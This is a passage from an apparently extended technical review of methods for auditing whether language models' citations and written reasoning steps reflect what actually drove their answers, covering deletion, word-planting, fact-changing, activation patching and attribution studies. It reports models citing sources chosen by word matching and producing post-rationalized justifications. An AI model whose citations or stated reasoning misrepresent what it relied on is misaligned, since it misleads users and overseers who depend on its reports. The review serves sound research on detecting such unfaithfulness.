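Two further sets gave similar results. On 81 questions from FRAMES, which links its questions to whole Wikipedia articles, BNR rose from 7 or 8 percent to about 89 percent. On 216 rebuilt long-document questions, BNR was 96.5 to 98.1 percent, but the models answered only 27 to 41 percent of these questions correctly with the full text, so each model's BNR is based on fewer than 90 questions.

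### Testing the model's own citations

REALHOP removes evidence that the benchmark marks as necessary, and its short-context prompt instructs models to give only the answer, so there are no citations to test. A model could have a BNR of 100 percent on such questions and still cite the wrong sentences when asked for a justification.

To test citations, the auditor should ask for a justification with citations in the original run, then delete the cited units, both one at a time and all together. As a control, the auditor should delete the same number of uncited units, chosen at random from text that could plausibly have been relevant. Running the model on the cited units alone tests whether they are enough to produce the same conclusion.

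Each new conclusion should also be compared with the model's original conclusion rather than with a reference answer. BNR leaves out wrong answers such as West Museum, even though their citations can be faithful. If the model's answer changes from West Museum when S3 is removed, then S3 influenced that answer, as the citation indicated.

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, ran a test of this kind on a search agent. The agent explored a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities joined by their relations, and cited the entities that supported its answer. It typically visited about twelve and cited about two. They dropped five questions that the model could answer without any documents, which left 25, and reran the agent on altered versions of the graph:

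| Change to the graph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Cited entities removed | 36% |
| Same number of uncited items removed at random | 84% |
| Only cited entities kept | 68% |
| Visited but uncited entities removed | 68% |

Removing the cited entities did much more damage than random removal, which is good evidence that the agent needed what it cited. Random removal, the control, changed 31 percent of the agent's answers while accuracy went up, so a changed answer alone is a noisy sign of influence.

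Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that citations leave out context that the agent relied on. The evidence for this agent is weak, since the fall in accuracy from 76 to 68 percent is a difference of only two questions. The evidence is stronger for two variants with stricter citation rules, where accuracy fell from 80 to 28 percent and from 72 to 24 percent when only the cited entities remained. The agent searched again each time, so it could find substitutes for missing entities, which may explain some of the questions it still answered correctly after cited entities were removed.

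### ProvenAI's four verdicts

Faizan and Alharthi give the four combinations of citation and influence these labels:

| | Removal changes the output enough | Removal changes it less |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

"Hallucinated citation" is an unfortunate name, because the document exists and may fully support the claim. "Possible post-rationalization" would be more accurate.

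Their influence score is 0.8 × the change in the answer + 0.2 × the change in the citations. The change in the answer is the share of distinct words across the old and new answers that appear in only one of them, and the change in the citations is calculated the same way. The cut-off is the median score for that question or a set minimum, whichever is higher.

For the question about Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood's nationality, one of the ten documents was used, one was a hallucinated citation, seven were influential but uncited, and one had low influence. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American filmmakers helped stabilize the answer.

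More likely, removing any one document changed most of the output. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so every document, including the supposedly hallucinated citation, must have scored at least about 0.65. The label means only that this document ranked below the median, not that its influence was small. A matched deletion of irrelevant text would show whether the score was responding to the documents' content or to any change in the input.

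The researchers skipped the removal test on their full set of 7,405 questions because it would have taken about eleven runs per question. Only this one worked example therefore directly supports the gap they describe between citation and influence. They also treat the 18-point difference between their citation score and answer accuracy as a sign of the same gap across the dataset, but neither figure measures influence.

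### Why an answer can survive

If removing the cited evidence doesn't change the conclusion, the citation may be post-rationalized. But the model may also have already known the answer, taken a shortcut, or had a second source for the same fact.

The simplest check for memory is to ask the question with no documents, but this misses partial memory. A model that already knows where *Winter Letters* is on display needs only S1 to answer the Hale question, so deleting S2 will not change its answer. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) used a stricter filter, discarding every question that their models could answer with any of the required documents missing. An auditor who applies this filter before testing citations can attribute more of the answers that survive deletion to shortcuts or repeated evidence rather than memory.

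Their later results also suggest that asking the model about each hop separately is an unreliable substitute for removal, because a model can use a document without being able to state the intermediate fact in it. When the documents were in different languages, the model failed the question about the first hop in up to 33 percent of the cases where it answered the full question correctly. Yet removing words from the first document lowered the probability of the correct answer, and that document accounted for at least a third of the measured effect.

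The auditor can check for a shortcut by adding a competing chain, as in REALHOP. If removing S1 leaves the answer unchanged when *Winter Letters* is the only manuscript in the text, but changes it when *Cedar Pages* is also there, the model probably found the answer by elimination.

### When two sentences say the same thing

Repeated evidence is the hardest case because it makes a well-used citation look useless. Add a fifth sentence to the Hale text, S5: "Visitors to Harbor Museum can see *Winter Letters*." Suppose that the model relies entirely on the text:

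| Deleted | Answer | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| S2 | Harbor Museum | 0 |
| S5 | Harbor Museum | 0 |
| S2 and S5 | Unknown | 1 |

When two cited sentences state the same fact, removing one at a time gives both a score of zero, even if the answer depends completely on that fact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. When every agent has an identical copy, removing any one of them appears to have no effect.

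The mistake can lead to other wrong conclusions. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate answers that come from the text from those that come from the model's own knowledge. If no deletion lowers the probability of the response, its rule attributes the whole response to the model's own knowledge. When every needed fact appears twice in the text, the rule could do this even for an answer that came entirely from the text.

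Removing sets of sentences fixes this. The auditor lists the facts that the conclusion needs, finds every sentence that states each fact, and deletes all of those sentences together. To divide the credit between sentences, one option is the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, apply to sentences. It averages what a sentence adds over every order in which the sentences could arrive:

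φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of sentences, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out sentence i, and v(S) is 1 if the model answers correctly from S and 0 if not. If the model needs S1 and either S2 or S5, then S1 gets 2/3, and S2 and S5 get 1/6 each. Leave-one-out would give them 1, 0 and 0. The exact calculation takes 2ⁿ runs, or 1,024 for ten sentences, so in practice researchers estimate credit from many random removals.

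Real documents repeat facts often enough to affect this test. In one benchmark of long documents with charts and tables, Yuan and colleagues found that about 20 percent of questions had a needed fact stated again outside the marked evidence. A human review suggested that the true figure was closer to a third. Among questions about financial reports, it was 54 percent.

They then tested four models on questions where the marked evidence had a copy. When they hid only the marked evidence, 76 to 94 percent of correct answers stayed correct, compared with 20 to 53 percent when they hid every copy they had found. For 41 to 56 percent of the correct answers, the usual test would have classified the marked evidence as unnecessary even though the answer depended on the fact it stated. Hiding the same area of random text changed far fewer answers. The samples were small (25 to 32 answers per model).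 Some facts also remained visible in figures or logos after the full masking, so the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

REALHOP reports signs of the same thing in LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long documents. A random fifth of each document was deleted, three separate times. If each answer depended on one irreplaceable spot, about 51 percent of correct answers (0.8³) would survive all three deletions. The actual figure was 75 to 82 percent, though lucky guesses may account for some of the difference.

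Searching for the key number or phrase finds most copies of the cited evidence, but it also finds unrelated uses of the same number. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, hiding every match covered three times as much text as a method in which a model checked each candidate. It also changed 9.5 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same, compared with 3.3 percent for the checking method. However, the checking method missed about half of the pages with copies. An auditor can reasonably search for candidates and have a person confirm them.

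Even a perfect set removal cannot show which sentence the model took a fact from when more than one sentence states it. If the model cites S2 and its answer disappears only when S2 and S5 are both removed, the auditor knows that the conclusion depends on the fact in S2. But the model may have read that fact in S5 and cited S2 afterward.

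## Testing whether citations follow use or word matching

A model that has already settled on an answer can still find a citation for it by looking for a passage with the same words. The planting test checks for this by putting some of the answer's words where they don't belong:

1. Ask a question, and record the answer and its citations.
2. Copy a few words from a cited statement to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for it.
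3. Ask again, leaving the original passage in place.
4. See whether the model now cites the altered passage for the same statement.

In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and supported the claim.

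### Where the 57 percent comes from

Wallat and colleagues devised the test and ran it on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then planted a cited phrase, usually about four tokens long, in one of three kinds of document:

| Where they planted the phrase | Cases | Original statement reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearances | Share of all cases |
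|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random document from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The 57 percent comes from the relevant but uncited documents and covers only the cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer. Wallat and colleagues reasonably dropped the other cases because they had no matching statement whose citations could be compared. Across all the cases they built, planting led to a citation in 39 percent. Neither figure is a share of the citations that Command R+ normally produces, so the paper's summary that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness goes beyond what the test shows.

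The count also includes cases where the model added a citation without dropping the old ones. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ answered Carl Weathers and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage as well as documents 1 and 2. The new citation is plainly bad, but the two old ones may still be faithful.

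To check whether an altered document actually supported the statement, Wallat and colleagues gave the model only that document. In the 273 relevant but uncited cases, the model produced the original statement 57 times (21 percent), compared with 111 times (41 percent) when it had all the documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably didn't contain the claim. The 57 exceptions are harder to interpret, since the answer may have come from the model's training data or been prompted by the planted words.

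### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control. They measured how often the model cites the same passage when nobody has planted anything in it, and subtracted:

Attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

Their model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original citation. From each sentence, they planted the four consecutive words with the most characters. To score the new answer, they found the sentence that shared the most words with the original sentence and checked which passage it cited. They kept every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared. With nothing planted, those words still came back in 60 to 74 percent of answers because the model had written them the first time.

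What the control shows depends on where the words go:

- In a passage that the search returned but the answer did not cite, the control rate is 0 percent. Taking the planted words out restores the original input exactly, and a model that runs without randomness then gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that claim.
- In a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence, the control rate is 100 percent if the scorer accepts a citation anywhere in the answer. The researchers chose these passages because the answer cited them.
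- In a passage brought in from another question, the control has to be measured, because the swap might attract a citation by itself. It rarely did, with 17 citations in 7,625 control records (0.2 percent).

On one dataset, the model's new answers cited 58 of 69 altered passages, or 84 percent. But the original answers, which served as the control, had cited all 69, so the rate attributable to word matching is 84 − 100 = −16 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only the sentence whose words they had planted, the control fell to 0 and the attributable rate became 13 percent. Wallat and colleagues had also scored the particular statement, so this problem doesn't account for their 55 percent.

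The table gives the attributable rates in percentage points. The questions in NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID come with passages from Wikipedia, and those in RAGTruth with passages from the web.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited | From another question | Cited elsewhere, any citation counts | Cited elsewhere, same claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 10.8 | −15.9 | 13.0 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | −21.1 | 13.0 |
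| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | −18.0 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | −10.4 | 10.6 |

Khan and Bhuyan treat the first column as their main result because deployed systems constantly retrieve passages they don't cite. The RAGTruth rate is about a fifth of the NQ rate for the same model and prompt, so a rate from one dataset shouldn't be quoted as a property of the model.

Because the control removes the planted words, it can't show whether any stray fragment at the end of a passage would attract a citation. An auditor could test this by planting four words from an unrelated answer. Varying the position would also help, since Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end.

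### Search agents trained to give correct answers

Developers now train some search agents by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards correct ones. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how often, in percent, each model's citation followed words planted in a retrieved but uncited passage.

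| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents did detectably better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. That difference was no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage from another question, or when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because the rewards never depended on which passage the agent cited.

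The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, which is fairly large relative to the base rates here. On NQ, an agent would have had to halve the base model's rate to be reasonably likely to show an improvement, and on RAGTruth the base rate was already below 7 percent. The confidence intervals are more informative. On HAGRID they exclude an improvement of more than 5 points for any of the three agents, but on NQ they include an improvement of almost 7 points for Search-R1.

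The agents also worked in an unfamiliar format. Their developers had trained them to run their own searches over several turns, but Khan and Bhuyan turned searching off and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in search skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model. The study also didn't include a model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the extra training.

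### Is one citation in seven unfaithful?

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one in seven citations is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. That rate matches the figures for NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is one in eleven. Across all three datasets, 145 of 1,123 citations are unfaithful, or about one in eight.

The larger problem is that the test counts citations that planted words can change, not citations that are unfaithful in unedited text. In the Heath Ledger example, the model correctly cited passage 1 in the original text and gave the bad citation only after the text was edited. The original citation may well have been faithful. The model could have read Ledger's name in passage 1 both times, and the planted words could have misled it only when it chose which passage to cite.

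Even when a citation moves to the altered passage, the reason can be hard to judge. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the passage does contain the claim's words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check any of the flagged cases by hand. Their own example is ambiguous because passage 4 was already about Batman and the Joker, and with the planted words it ended "Heath Ledger plays the", which comes close to stating half the claim.

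The test can also miss unfaithful citations. Suppose a model remembers that Ledger played the Joker and then looks for a passage with matching words. It will often still cite passage 1, because that passage matches the whole claim better than four stray words do. The 14 percent rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on unfaithful citations. The test does show that word overlap alone can sometimes determine which passage this model cites. It is also a fair way to compare models given the same questions and passages.

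### Changing a fact instead of planting words

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory. They took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. The model relied on the passages if it gave the false value, and on memory if it repeated the original.

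Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct repeated the original value in 35 of 426 clear cases, or 8.2 percent. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 1.2 to 15.7 percent. All 35 claims from memory had citations, as did 96 percent of the claims from the passages, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell whether a claim came from memory or from a passage.

This count also depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For the same model, the rate was 4.6 percent when the date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3 percent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may reject an absurd date even if it would normally have used the passage. The opposite error is also possible. Of 220 claims that the model could also produce without any passages, 191 followed the edited text. This shows that the model usually follows the passages when they conflict with its memory,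 but unedited passages create no such conflict, so either source could have supplied the answer.

The titles need to be edited in this test as well. Abbas and colleagues at first edited only the body text, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the original year. Correcting this roughly halved their rates. Stronger models may also detect the edit. Qwen2.5-14B gave both values and disputed the source in about a quarter of its cases, which the smaller Qwen models almost never did.

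The two tests catch different failures, so they may flag different claims even when their rates are similar. A model that reads Ledger's name in passage 1 but picks its citation by matching words can fail the planting test and pass the changed-fact test. A model that answers from memory and keeps citing the right article does the reverse.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether checks that need less compute could find the claims from memory. They used AUROC, the chance that a check ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. An entailment classifier did no better than guessing, which they attribute to models choosing citations that agree with what they wrote. That explanation doesn't fit their edited passages, where none of the 35 claims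 from memory had a cited passage containing the claimed value, so a good classifier should have rejected them all. The explanation is more convincing for unedited passages, because a passage that agrees with the model's memory does support the claim.

### Looking inside the model

Unlike planting or changing facts, which test a model from the outside, activation patching changes the model's internal computation. As a model processes text, each layer computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different outputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and sees how the output changes.

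*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising copies activations from the normal ("clean") run into the altered ("corrupted") run to find which are sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Noising copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run to find which are necessary for that behaviour. The removal test also checks sufficiency and necessity, but for parts of the text instead of parts of the model.

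Van Dort and Heuss used patching to study how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decides whether to cite. In one of their examples, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. In the corrupted run, an irrelevant sentence with the same structure replaces the document. Once the model has written "Kampala", it can open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers subtract the model's raw score (logit) for the full stop from its score for the bracket, and then calculate:

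Score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and patching one component into the corrupted run raises it to 0. The score is (0 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.5, so patching that component restored half of the preference for citing.

The results suggest that the model depends heavily on matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour, even though the question is identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers also contribute to the decision to cite. Corrupting a single attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) could remove more than 60 percent of the citing behaviour, while restoring a single head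 typically recovered only 10 to 30 percent.

If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the model's internal representation of the answer should strongly influence which document it cites. Van Dort and Heuss found that this representation was not among the strongest influences, and they suggest that the model may choose citations by a process that runs in parallel with answering. The answer's position still matters, because the later layers gather the signals for the citation decision there.

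This is good evidence that name matching plays a part, but the experiment could exaggerate its role. The irrelevant sentences were about other subjects, so the document with the matching name was always the useful one. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would match the name without being useful, like the one about nightlife in the Berlin example. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they can't say how far answering and citing overlap.

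Another study of model internals suggests that this may not hold for every model. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared correct and incorrect citations in long reports by two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The feed-forward layers, which researchers associate with recalling stored knowledge, were more active when a citation was correct. A model may recall a fact and read it at the same time, so signs of recall are not enough to mark a citation as post-rationalized. When the citation was correct, the activity associated with reading and with recall pointed in similar directions in the smaller model but contributed different information in the larger one. However, the study measured whether the source supported the claim, not whether the model had used the source.

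### When the answer takes several steps

Most of these experiments used questions that one passage can answer. The main exception is van Dort and Heuss's test on 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which usually need two documents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cited all the required documents and no others in 0.1 percent of cases. The figure rose to 2.4 percent when they amplified, by a factor of 1.2, the components they had linked to citing. The planting and patching studies used models from 2024 or agents trained from one of them.

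The increase suggests that the same components affect citations in multi-hop answers, but the low starting point probably understates the model's ability. The scorer missed citations in unexpected formats, such as "from Document 1". *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) reports much better results for the same model with worked examples in the prompt and a more lenient measure. The model cited 54 percent of the required documents on MuSiQue questions that it had answered correctly. Amplification also does not make citations more faithful in the causal sense. It makes the model more likely to cite, and on single-fact questions it slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents too.

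Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models, including the much newer GPT-5.2, and counted only correctly answered questions so that a wrong answer couldn't explain a missing citation. GPT-5.2 always cited the required document when a question needed only one, but it cited only 87 percent of the required documents on the multi-hop questions in MuSiQue. Models most often cited the document that contained the answer's words and were worse at citing documents from earlier hops.

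Word matching would produce this pattern. In the version of the Evan Hale chain that runs through catalogue entry E7, the sentence about the son shares a name with the question, and the sentence about the museum shares one with the answer. The sentence that lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 shares a name with neither, so a model that chooses citations by matching names is unlikely to cite it, even though the argument fails without it.

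Other results show that matching the answer's words can't be the whole explanation. Most of the models cited almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, where the word "yes" or "no" doesn't help find the document. They also tended to cite more completely when they had to work out the time between two events than when one document contained the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document containing the answer word for word draws attention away from the others. Another possible reason is that the time questions name both events, so both documents match the question.

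An auditor running the planting test on a multi-step justification should test each step separately and plant words without changing the problem the model has to solve. Suppose the model cites S1 for its first step, that Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters*. The auditor could add "wrote *Winter Letters*" to a sentence about the museum's opening hours. Adding it to S3, the sentence about the nephew, would change the problem, because a reader could then take the text to mean that the nephew wrote both manuscripts.

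The auditor also has to drop Khan and Bhuyan's rule of one citation per sentence, since a conclusion that joins two facts needs two sources. The auditor should instead record which sources each step gained and lost. If the conclusion cites the opening hours along with S1 and S2, the reader has one useless source to ignore, but if the opening hours replace S1, the reader can no longer verify that the manuscript is the son's.

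## Tracing the conclusion through the written steps

A model that writes out its reasoning reads its earlier steps as it writes later ones. In the Evan Hale example, it might take from S1 that Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters*, record that as step 1, and then use step 1 to find the museum. S1 would then affect the answer mainly through step 1. An auditor who checks only whether the model drew on S1 while writing "Harbor Museum" would wrongly conclude that S1 hardly mattered.

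Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Each row lists the direct influences on one piece of the model's text, scaled to add up to 1:

| Influence on | S1 | S2 | S3 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters*) | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | |
| Answer (Harbor Museum) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

The direct effect of S1 on the answer is 0.05. Its indirect effect, through step 1, is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so its total effect is 0.77. Counting only direct effects would make S2 seem three times as important as S1, although S1's total effect is about five times that of S2.

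A removal test can measure either effect, depending on whether the model rewrites the steps. If the auditor deletes S1 and the model writes a new justification, the change in the answer reflects the total effect. If the auditor deletes S1 but keeps the original steps, the model can still read who wrote *Winter Letters* in step 1, so the change reflects only the direct effect. Many automatic methods keep the original steps because scoring existing text takes much less computation than generating new text.

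### Attribution methods

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes random sets of sentences from the source text and records how probable the model's original response is each time. It then fits a linear model:

score ≈ b + w₁ × (S1 present) + w₂ × (S2 present) + …

Each "present" term is 1 or 0, and the weight w is the sentence's credit. Random sets sometimes leave out both copies of a repeated fact, so both copies get some credit. The fit is only approximate when the answer depends on S1 and S2 together, because it adds up separate contributions. The method also keeps the original response fixed, so if the auditor asks only about the final sentence, the earlier steps remain in the context and the weights show direct effects.

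To recover the indirect part, Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, built a method called CAGE. For every sentence the model wrote, CAGE uses an existing attribution method to score the influence of each source sentence and each earlier written sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1, as in the table above. It then multiplies the influences along every path from a source sentence to the answer and adds the paths together:

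Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

A is the table of direct influences, A² covers paths with one step in between, A³ covers paths with two, and I is the identity matrix. The sum always ends, because a sentence can't influence an earlier one. For S1 it gives 0.77.

Walker and Ewetz tried five scoring methods with and without the graph, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used short math problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. They measured coverage, the fraction of real sentences whose credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The graph raised coverage by 40 percent on average, and in the best case from 0.196 to 0.458. In removal tests, they deleted the highest-ranked sentences first and tracked how fast the original response's probability fell. The graph did better in all 80 main comparisons, but the average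 gains were smaller, at 16 percent on the math problems and 11 percent on the other two datasets.

The removal results are better evidence of influence than coverage, because coverage is higher when credit is spread evenly over the sentences a solver should need, and a model may not have used them evenly. Setting negative scores to zero loses information. If S3, the sentence about the nephew, made Harbor Museum less likely by drawing the model toward *Cedar Pages*, CAGE would record no influence. But Walker and Ewetz found that allowing negative values made the results worse. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite.

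*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that scores every pair of units in a model's input and output. A unit is a sentence of the input, a step in the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering) or a part of the answer. AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, leaves everything else in place, and computes how the log-probability of each later unit changes. A linear fit turns those changes into scores. Four source sentences, two steps and an answer would take seven deletions and one run on the full text. The scores measure direct effects, and AttriCoT doesn't combine them along paths, so a reader has to trace the route from S1 through step 1 to the answer. The method also requires the model's log-probabilities for text that the auditor supplies.

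Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and five datasets covering math, science, general exam questions and logic puzzles. For each unit of output, they deleted up to a fifth of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the log-probability of that output fell. AttriCoT did best among methods that use similar amounts of compute in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. On grade-school math its lead over the closest competitor was 3 to 19 percent, depending on the model, which is less than the 15 to 30 percent given in the paper's introduction. The test also favors AttriCoT somewhat, because AttriCoT ranks units by the same quantity the test measures.

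Wei and colleagues also asked the models to rank the earlier units by importance. On grade-school math, these rankings scored only 40 to 54 percent as high as AttriCoT, even with the better of two prompts. A citation is also a model's own report of what mattered, so this result is a reason to distrust citations, at least from models of this size.

The scores also suggest that the four models relied heavily on the input in their first steps, relied on it less as they built on their own text, and returned to it somewhere between halfway and four-fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models were then checking an answer they had already reached, but have not yet confirmed this.

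### Human labels and the model's response to removal

An attribution method can aim to find the sentences a person would mark as evidence, or the sentences whose removal changes the model's output. Mohapatra (2026), in *UltraBERT-JEV*, provides a comparison that keeps these apart. The model is a small one that picks an option from a list without writing any text. Mohapatra added a component, called an evidence head, that highlights supporting sentences. Its training labels were partly sentences that people had marked and partly sentences that a language model had chosen. Mohapatra compared it with three other methods on 889 questions that had human-marked evidence:

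| Method | Match with human-marked sentences | Prediction of the response to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| AT2 (learned weights on attention) | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| ContextCite | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Evidence head | 0.55 | not measured |

The first column is average precision, which is high when the marked sentences rank near the top. The second is a rank correlation that shows how well a method predicts which deletions will shift the model's confidence in its answer the most. In both columns, 1 is a perfect score.

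The evidence head matches people best, but nobody knows how well it predicts the model's behavior. Mohapatra trained it after freezing the rest of the model, so it did not influence how the model decides. ContextCite is the better choice for an auditor who wants to know what the model relied on, although it took 1,860 milliseconds per question, compared with 68 for the head.

### Deleting the steps

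All of this assumes that the written steps affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asking for the answer. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. They also planted mistakes in the reasoning. In a problem about 24 percent of 30 percent of a population, they changed the 24 to 20, and the model switched its answer from 7.2 to 4.67 percent. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

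Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When AI Shows Its Work, Is It Actually Working?*, ran three tests on 16 models, using only the text that the models returned:

- Necessity: delete one step, show the model the others, and ask for the answer. The score is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer.
- Sufficiency: show the model one step alone. The score is the share of steps that recover the original answer.
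- Order: shuffle the steps three times and count how often the answer changes.

A justification with six steps takes 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 runs. If a model works through its steps, necessity should be high and sufficiency low, and shuffling should often change the answer. For most of the general-purpose models, the results were the opposite. This table shows necessity in percent:

| Model | Movie-review sentiment | Grade-school math | Medical questions |
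|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| o4-mini | 88 | 88 | 24 |

In one medical case, a man develops kidney injury and a mottled rash two weeks after a cardiac catheterization. Claude Opus 4.6-R lists the findings step by step and diagnoses cholesterol embolization. Across 486 such questions, deleting any one step changed its answer less than 2 percent of the time, and 89 percent of its steps were each enough alone to recover the answer. Shuffling its steps changed 2.4 percent of its math answers and 22.4 percent of its sentiment answers.

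The first version of the paper covered ten models and four tasks. The April 2026 version covers 16 models and six tasks. One of the added models, o4-mini, had a necessity of 74 to 88 percent on every task except the medical one. Basu and Chakraborty now conclude that reinforcement learning for reasoning is the strongest predictor of whether a model depends on its steps. The medical figure for Claude Opus 4.6-R is the same in both versions.

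The o4-mini figures are hard to believe. The paper combines the first two tests into one score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency), which is 0.87 for o4-mini on sentiment. Since necessity is 88 percent, sufficiency must be about 1 percent, meaning that o4-mini repeated its original verdict only about 1 percent of the time when given a movie review and one of its own steps. Random guessing between the two possible verdicts would repeat it about half the time. Most likely, many replies were blank or unreadable, perhaps because hidden reasoning used up the token limit, and were counted as changed answers. DeepSeek-R1-32B's 91 percent necessity on grade-school math raises a similar doubt, because its implied sufficiency is only about 5 percent even though the model was given the whole problem.

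Basu and Chakraborty found a related fault in their own program for reading answers in a news-classification task. The program was reading category names as answers when Claude Opus 4.6-R had only mentioned them in passing. Fixing it raised the model's measured accuracy from 27 to 86 percent and cut its necessity from 73 to 3.5 percent. High necessity with low accuracy is therefore a warning sign of this kind of fault. Other results in the paper still show that pattern, such as Nemotron-Ultra's 73 percent necessity and 26 percent accuracy on the medical questions.

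### When the model rebuilds a deleted step

The low figures have a different weakness. The prompts in all three tests include the original question, so a model can work out the missing step again without writing it down. The sufficiency prompt for sentiment includes an instruction to rely only on the one step, but the whole review comes after it. As with repeated evidence, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored the step the first time, because the model could have recovered the same information from the question.

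Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that their estimate is biased if the model compensates for a missing step. They argue that this is unlikely because the order test gives similar results. But a model that can rebuild a missing step can also put shuffled steps back in order, so neither test would detect its reliance on the steps. They also argue that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 independent routes to an answer for redundancy to explain its 0.1 percent necessity. Under their own formula, 1,000 is the maximum. Two routes are enough, because if either leads to the answer, deleting a step from one doesn't change the answer.

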